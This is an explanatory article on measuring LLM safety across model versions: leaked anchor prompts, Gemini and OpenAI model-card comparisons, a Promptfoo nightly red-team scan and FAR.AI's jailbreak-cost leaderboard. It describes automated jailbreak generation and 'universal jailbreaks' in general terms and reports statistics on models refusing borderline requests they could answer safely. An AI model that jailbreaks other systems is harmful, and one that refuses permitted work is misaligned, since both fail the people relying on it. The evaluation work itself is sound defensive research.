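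Giving each attacker a single rating is also a strong simplification. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) points out that such ratings rule out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and cites research in which the ratings poorly fitted the results of about 200 chess programs. Attack generators can specialise in the same way, so that one that writes poems beats version A and one that forges messages beats version B. To detect this, a team needs results for every pair of attacker and target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* reports a grid of more than 600 such pairs, which lets readers check whether an attacker that is strong on average is strong against every target.

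### When the anchors leak

A team without a reference model can link the months through its anchor prompts, but if those prompts leak into training data, they do more damage than a leak would in an ordinary fixed test. Suppose the anchors are March prompts, and version B would normally score 13% on them and 18% on the April prompts. The April attacks are then 0.38 logits harder. If the anchors leak and B's rate on them falls to 8%, B looks safer than it is, and the April attacks appear to be 0.93 logits harder than March's.

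The error also makes every version after B look safer than it is. In May the team retires the leaked anchors and uses the April prompts instead. Version C never trained on any of these prompts, and 18% of them succeed against it. On the distorted scale, this corresponds to a March rate of 8%, although the correct figure is about 13%.

Some methods tolerate anchors that change a little. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* notes that its link requires only that the anchor set be stable as a whole, so an anchor that becomes easier can offset one that becomes harder. A leak tends to make all the exposed anchors easier to resist, so the changes don't cancel out. The method also discards anchors with statistically unreliable estimates, but a leaked anchor's estimate can be precise and still wrong.

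A reference model downloaded before the leak can't have trained on the anchors. In the example, it still puts the April attacks 0.41 above March's, while the estimate linked through the anchors is 0.93. This difference is a warning, but it could be due to chance. If the rates are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors with 100 anchors and 1.9 with 500. A team that waits for a significant result may report several months of scores on a shifted scale, so it should probably stop linking through the anchors as soon as the two estimates start to diverge.

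## What do developers, tool makers and evaluators do now?

Suppose the museum's chatbot runs on a commercial model, and the provider announces a new version that it says is safer. To judge that claim, the museum's team needs to know whether the old model was tested on the new attacks, which version of the attack generator produced them, and whether any attacks stayed the same. It also needs to know how uncertain the scores are and whether anyone checked the judge. The same questions apply when the team chooses a testing tool or reads an outside evaluator's ranking.

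### Google's one-step comparisons

Google DeepMind publishes a model card with each Gemini release, a short summary of how it built and tested the model. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives automated safety results as differences from the previous model, with no score for either. Google DeepMind kept this format for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) in August and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) in September.

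| New model | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

The figures are percentage points, and lower is better in every column. Unjustified refusals are refusals of borderline requests that the model could have answered safely.

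All four cards repeat the warning in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* from December 2025 that results aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. Both the prompts and the judge may therefore have changed between any two rows of the table.

The comparison within each row is probably sound. Google DeepMind computed the results with the improved evaluations, which implies that it ran the old model on them too. Each row is then equivalent to running versions A and B on the April attacks.

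The cards give neither margins of error nor the number of prompts, so a reader can't tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. If about 10% of replies broke the rules, it would take about 250 separate prompts for each version to distinguish a difference of 5.4 points from chance, and about 45,000 for a difference of 0.4 points. Testing both versions on the same prompts would reduce both numbers.

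The written summaries don't always match the figures either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the model "outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone", although text safety was 0.10 points worse and multilingual safety 0.11 points worse. Only image safety had improved, by 0.33 points. In July, a multilingual gain of 5.45 points counted as outperforming the previous model, but in September Google DeepMind said that a model with a loss of 5.4 points had "regressed slightly".

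### What the manual review adds

Google DeepMind expects its automated results to vary, so people review the replies that the judge flags and look for egregious or dangerous material. This is useful because a percentage doesn't show how bad the failures are.

According to the September card, the review found that losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". A reply that isn't egregious may still break the rules, so without separate counts for the two categories, a reader can't tell how much of the 5.4-point multilingual loss was real. The same sentence appears in the February, May, July and August cards, whether multilingual safety had improved or worsened, so readers can learn little from it about any particular release.

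Reviewing only flagged replies also leaves out the harmful ones that the judge missed. And if people review only the new model's flagged replies, they may wrongly dismiss a regression. Suppose the judge flags 85 of 500 replies from version A and 90 from version B, and people find that 20 of B's are false alarms. B now has 70 real failures and looks safer than A, which still has 85. But if 19 of A's flagged replies are false alarms too, A has only 66, and B is still slightly worse. The Gemini cards don't show whether people reviewed the old model's replies too. Google DeepMind doesn't subtract false alarms from the published differences, so this affects only how readers interpret those figures.

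A second check is red teaming by specialists from outside the model's development team. These specialists found that Gemini 3.8 Flash was similar to or better than 3.7 Flash on content safety, even though its automated multilingual score had worsened. The model card doesn't show which languages the specialists used, so the two results may not conflict.

### What the one-step comparisons lose

By adding the rows, a reader can try to reconstruct the trend from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Text safety improves by about 4.5 points and multilingual safety by about 3.1. Unjustified refusals rise by about 3.0 points. No single step was larger than 1.1 points, and each card describes such refusals as low, but the losses all went in the same direction. (Refusing more often can make a model look safer. That can't be the whole explanation here, because in August text safety and unjustified refusals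 both got worse.)

These totals are rough because each step used its own version of the test. Adding the gains can show progress where there has been none. In an invented example, developers train each version of a chatbot against the attacks that are popular at the time. Version B does four points better than A on April's attacks, C four points better than B on May's, and D four points better than C on June's, for a total of twelve points. But if each version has also lost some resistance to older attacks, D may be no safer than A against March's attacks.

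Random errors accumulate as well. If each of the four differences had a standard error of one point, their total would have a standard error of two.

Customers face this problem whenever they skip a version. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated index, lists the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 21 July and 2 September. If the museum moved straight from 3.5 Flash to 3.8, no card would compare the two. The rough totals suggest that safety would be about the same and unjustified refusals would be two points higher. To check this, the museum's team would have to run both models on its own attacks while 3.5 Flash was still available.

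Publishing the scores behind each difference would solve part of this problem. Anthropic did this in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on its revised test. Readers could see that Opus 4's score had fallen since May, which the difference alone wouldn't have shown.

One argument against publishing scores is that readers may mistake a high failure rate on a test full of difficult cases for the rate in ordinary use. Publishing only the difference between two models' scores avoids some of that confusion, but a developer can also publish the scores with an explanation. OpenAI does this in its GPT-5.6 system card, where it warns that its error rates don't represent average use.

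A fixed comparison model would also help, and Google DeepMind already has one for part of its human red teaming. For all four Flash releases from 3.5 to 3.8, specialists compared the new model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on possible problems outside Google's strict policies. They found "no egregious concerns" each time, but the model cards contain no figures. If Google DeepMind also ran the automated tests on 3.1 Pro at every release and published the scores, readers could see how much the tests had changed.

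The written methods are also hard to trace. For the evaluation approach, the 3.8 Flash card refers to the 3.7 card, which refers to the 3.6 card, and so on back to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. A reader in September 2026 therefore ends up at a document from December 2025, although Google DeepMind has revised the evaluations since. In the 3.7 and 3.8 cards, the column heading names the immediate predecessor as the comparison model, but a note under the results for tone names Gemini 3 Flash. The note is probably left over from an earlier card.

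For its larger Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind has published a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). One section describes how the company evaluates the severity of jailbreaks and the model's robustness to them. It covers cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm. Considering severity helps with regression testing, because a success rate alone can't distinguish a jailbreak that produces one mildly harmful reply from one that produces a dangerous set of instructions.

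### OpenAI's moving baseline

In its cards for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also compares new models with old ones, but it warns readers about changes to the older models, whereas Google DeepMind warns about changes to the test. In the first card, OpenAI explains that comparison values come from "recent snapshots" of the earlier models and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. It uses similar wording in an August update, which refers to the latest versions of those models.

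Using the latest version as the baseline suits a customer who is deciding whether to switch today, but it can hide a gradual decline. Suppose model A has a 12% attack success rate at launch. The provider then updates it without changing its name, and the rate on the same attacks rises to 15%. If model B launches with a rate of 15%, it shows no regression from the latest version of A, but it is three percentage points worse than A was at launch. If updates have instead made A safer, B can show a regression from the latest version but none from the launch version.

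A provider can report both comparisons by keeping the launch version and running it alongside the latest one. If it can run only one of these versions, the latest is better for customers about to switch, and the launch version is better for tracking a trend.

The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it built its *Production Benchmarks*, the harder tests based on real conversations, around cases in which its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses". This keeps the tests from being too easy, but it gives a new model the same advantage as the set of 60 prompts that had all succeeded against version A. An improvement on these tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

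The main metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break the relevant policy. A model could score perfectly by refusing every request, so evaluators also need to measure how often it refuses harmless ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning here that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The requests came from real use and from human red teamers. The museum's team would similarly send version B some ordinary questions about the quiz as well as attacks. Without those questions, the team couldn't tell whether a fall in the attack success rate from 18% to 12% was a real improvement or happened because the chatbot had stopped discussing the quiz at all.

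As well as stored conversations, OpenAI uses mental health tests in which a program plays an adversarial user (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). This program effectively generates attacks, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same version of it for both.

Model settings can also complicate a comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card plots performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, instead of giving a single score. A museum team could plot its attack success rates the same way. If version B is safer than A at high effort but less safe at low effort, a single score would hide the regression from a team whose chatbot runs at low effort to save money.

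OpenAI also keeps a dated change log for the GPT-6 Astra card. Six days after publication, it revised the alignment section to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. This matters because developers can't have trained a model on a test that didn't exist yet. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A log like this lets readers see what changed, which is harder when a developer replaces the file without saying so.

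### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer may also release the same model with different sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same language model. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

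This arrangement makes it possible to locate a regression. In an invented example, the museum runs its chatbot both with and without an outside filter, and sends the same attacks to both configurations of versions A and B:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30% | 12% |
| Version B | 30% | 18% |

The underlying model resists the attacks as well as before, so the developers should first look at the filter, or at how well it catches the new version's replies. If the first column had risen from 30% to 45% and the second from 12% to 18%, the filter would still stop 60% of the attacks that get past the model, and the model would be the likely cause. A team that tests only the finished product sees the same rise from 12% to 18% in both cases.

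### A nightly scan with Promptfoo

Most teams that build on a commercial model can't reproduce a large developer's evaluations, but they can use a testing tool such as Promptfoo. Its guide to detecting drift covers much of what a small team needs. It recommends saving the first results as a baseline, keeping the test configuration under version control, testing in the same environment each time, and investigating sudden changes in either direction. Investigating improvements is particularly useful because a falling attack success rate can mean that the attacks have become weaker.

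Promptfoo also recommends combining generated attacks, which cover a broad range of weaknesses, with custom tests, which check specific behaviour the team wants to preserve, such as refusing to give out the chief executive's phone number. The custom tests work as a small anchor set. Promptfoo calls their results deterministic, but two of its four examples use a language model as the judge, so the results can vary. The sample alarm for custom tests goes off when the pass rate falls below 95%. With four tests, one failure lowers the rate to 75%, so a single mistake by the judge can trigger it.

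The sample script for nightly attacks in Promptfoo's guide doesn't fully follow the guide's advice. Promptfoo advises users to rerun existing tests with `redteam eval`, but the script uses `redteam run`, which the guide describes as generating tests and then evaluating them. If the machine that runs the script has no stored tests, a team that copies it may generate a new attack set every night and compare the results as if the attacks were the same.

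The script also uses the latest release of Promptfoo each time. A new release could change how the tool writes attacks or scores replies, even if the team's configuration file stays the same. The museum's team should specify an exact release and update it on a day when the chatbot doesn't change.

Promptfoo gives the script's 15% limit as an example and says the right limit depends on the application and the team's risk tolerance. But any fixed limit is unreliable with a test this small. The sample configuration specifies ten tests for each of six plugins, the parts of the tool that cover different kinds of weakness. If that gives 60 independent tests, an unchanged chatbot with a true attack success rate of 12% will exceed the limit by chance on about 18% of nights, and one with a true rate of 18% will stay within it on about 34% of nights. Variation between generation runs would make both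 kinds of error more common.

Promptfoo also recommends tracking single categories, where the results are even less certain. One success in ten tests is a 10% rate, but its Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Rewording the same ten tests with several jailbreak techniques produces more prompts, but they still cover the same ten goals.

The guide's table of likely causes could also mislead a team that has regenerated its attacks. For a rising attack success rate, Promptfoo lists weaker safety training, a disabled safeguard and a changed prompt. For a fluctuating rate, it lists random variation in the replies, request limits and infrastructure problems. Neither list includes stronger attacks or a changed judge, although Promptfoo's warning about regeneration implies that stronger attacks are a possible cause.

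A small change to the routine would fix most of this. On nights when the museum's team doesn't generate new attacks, it would run the stored ones. When it does generate new attacks, it would first run them on the chatbot version it has already tested, using the feature that sends the same tests to several models. The alarm would then compare that version with the new one on the same attacks, with a margin that allows for chance.

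### Outside evaluators and changing rulers

An outside evaluator can test models from many developers with the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into their basic parts and recombines them automatically. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models it tested. It looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area.

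The leaderboard's main measure is the estimated cost of finding such a jailbreak with the toolkit, and this cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. Cost has an advantage over a success rate with a fixed number of tries because two models that resist every attack in a short test may differ greatly in how long they would resist a persistent attacker.

But a cost can change without the model changing, just as a success rate can. In an invented example, finding a universal jailbreak for version A costs £1,000 in March. The evaluator then adds to its toolkit, and in April finding one for version B costs £500. Version B may be easier to break, the toolkit may have become more efficient, or computing prices may have fallen. To find out, the evaluator has to run the April toolkit on version A, and should use the same prices for both versions.

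The three-quarters rule can also exaggerate a small change, because an attack that works on 76 of 100 requests counts as universal and one that works on 74 doesn't. If version B is only slightly weaker than A, a cheap attack may reach the threshold, and the reported cost may fall sharply. The success rates of the best attacks at several levels of spending would show whether that had happened.

MLCommons hides the official prompts in AILuminate and grades systems relative to reference models. Relative grading can keep a grade stable when the prompts change. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 6% of the prompts and the reference model to 12%, so the chatbot fails half as often. If harder prompts raise the rates to 9% and 18%, the ratio stays the same. But if MLCommons switched to a reference model that failed on only 6% of the original prompts, the unchanged chatbot would fail as often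 as the reference model. Grades are therefore comparable over time only if the reference models stay the same, or if the evaluator runs the old and new ones side by side when replacing them.

Public institutes have also published some of what a comparison needs. In their joint work on agent hijacking, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute reported results for old and new attacks against the same model, which showed how much stronger the new attacks were. NIST and the UK institute have published statistical methods for reporting uncertainty.

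The table compares Google's four Flash cards from 2026 and Promptfoo's guide with examples from other organisations. "Silent" means the document doesn't address the question.

| Question | Google DeepMind's Flash cards | Promptfoo's guide | Examples elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old model face the new attacks? | Implied | Shows how to test several models, but doesn't tell users to do so when regenerating | OpenAI reports values for the latest versions of earlier models; Anthropic retested Claude Opus 4 in August 2025 |
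| Which version of the generator wrote the attacks? | Silent | Tells users to record the configuration, but the sample script installs the latest release | Anthropic's researchers ask Bloom users to cite the full configuration |
| Do any attacks stay the same? | Silent | Yes, between regenerations | OpenAI retests jailbreaks from earlier periods |
| How uncertain are the scores? | Expects variation, but gives no figures | Mentions fluctuation, but gives no margins of error | Anthropic gave margins of error in August 2025 |
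| Has anyone checked the judge? | People review flagged replies | Silent | OpenAI examined its grader's errors for GPT-5.2 Instant; MLCommons keeps replies and scores for auditors |
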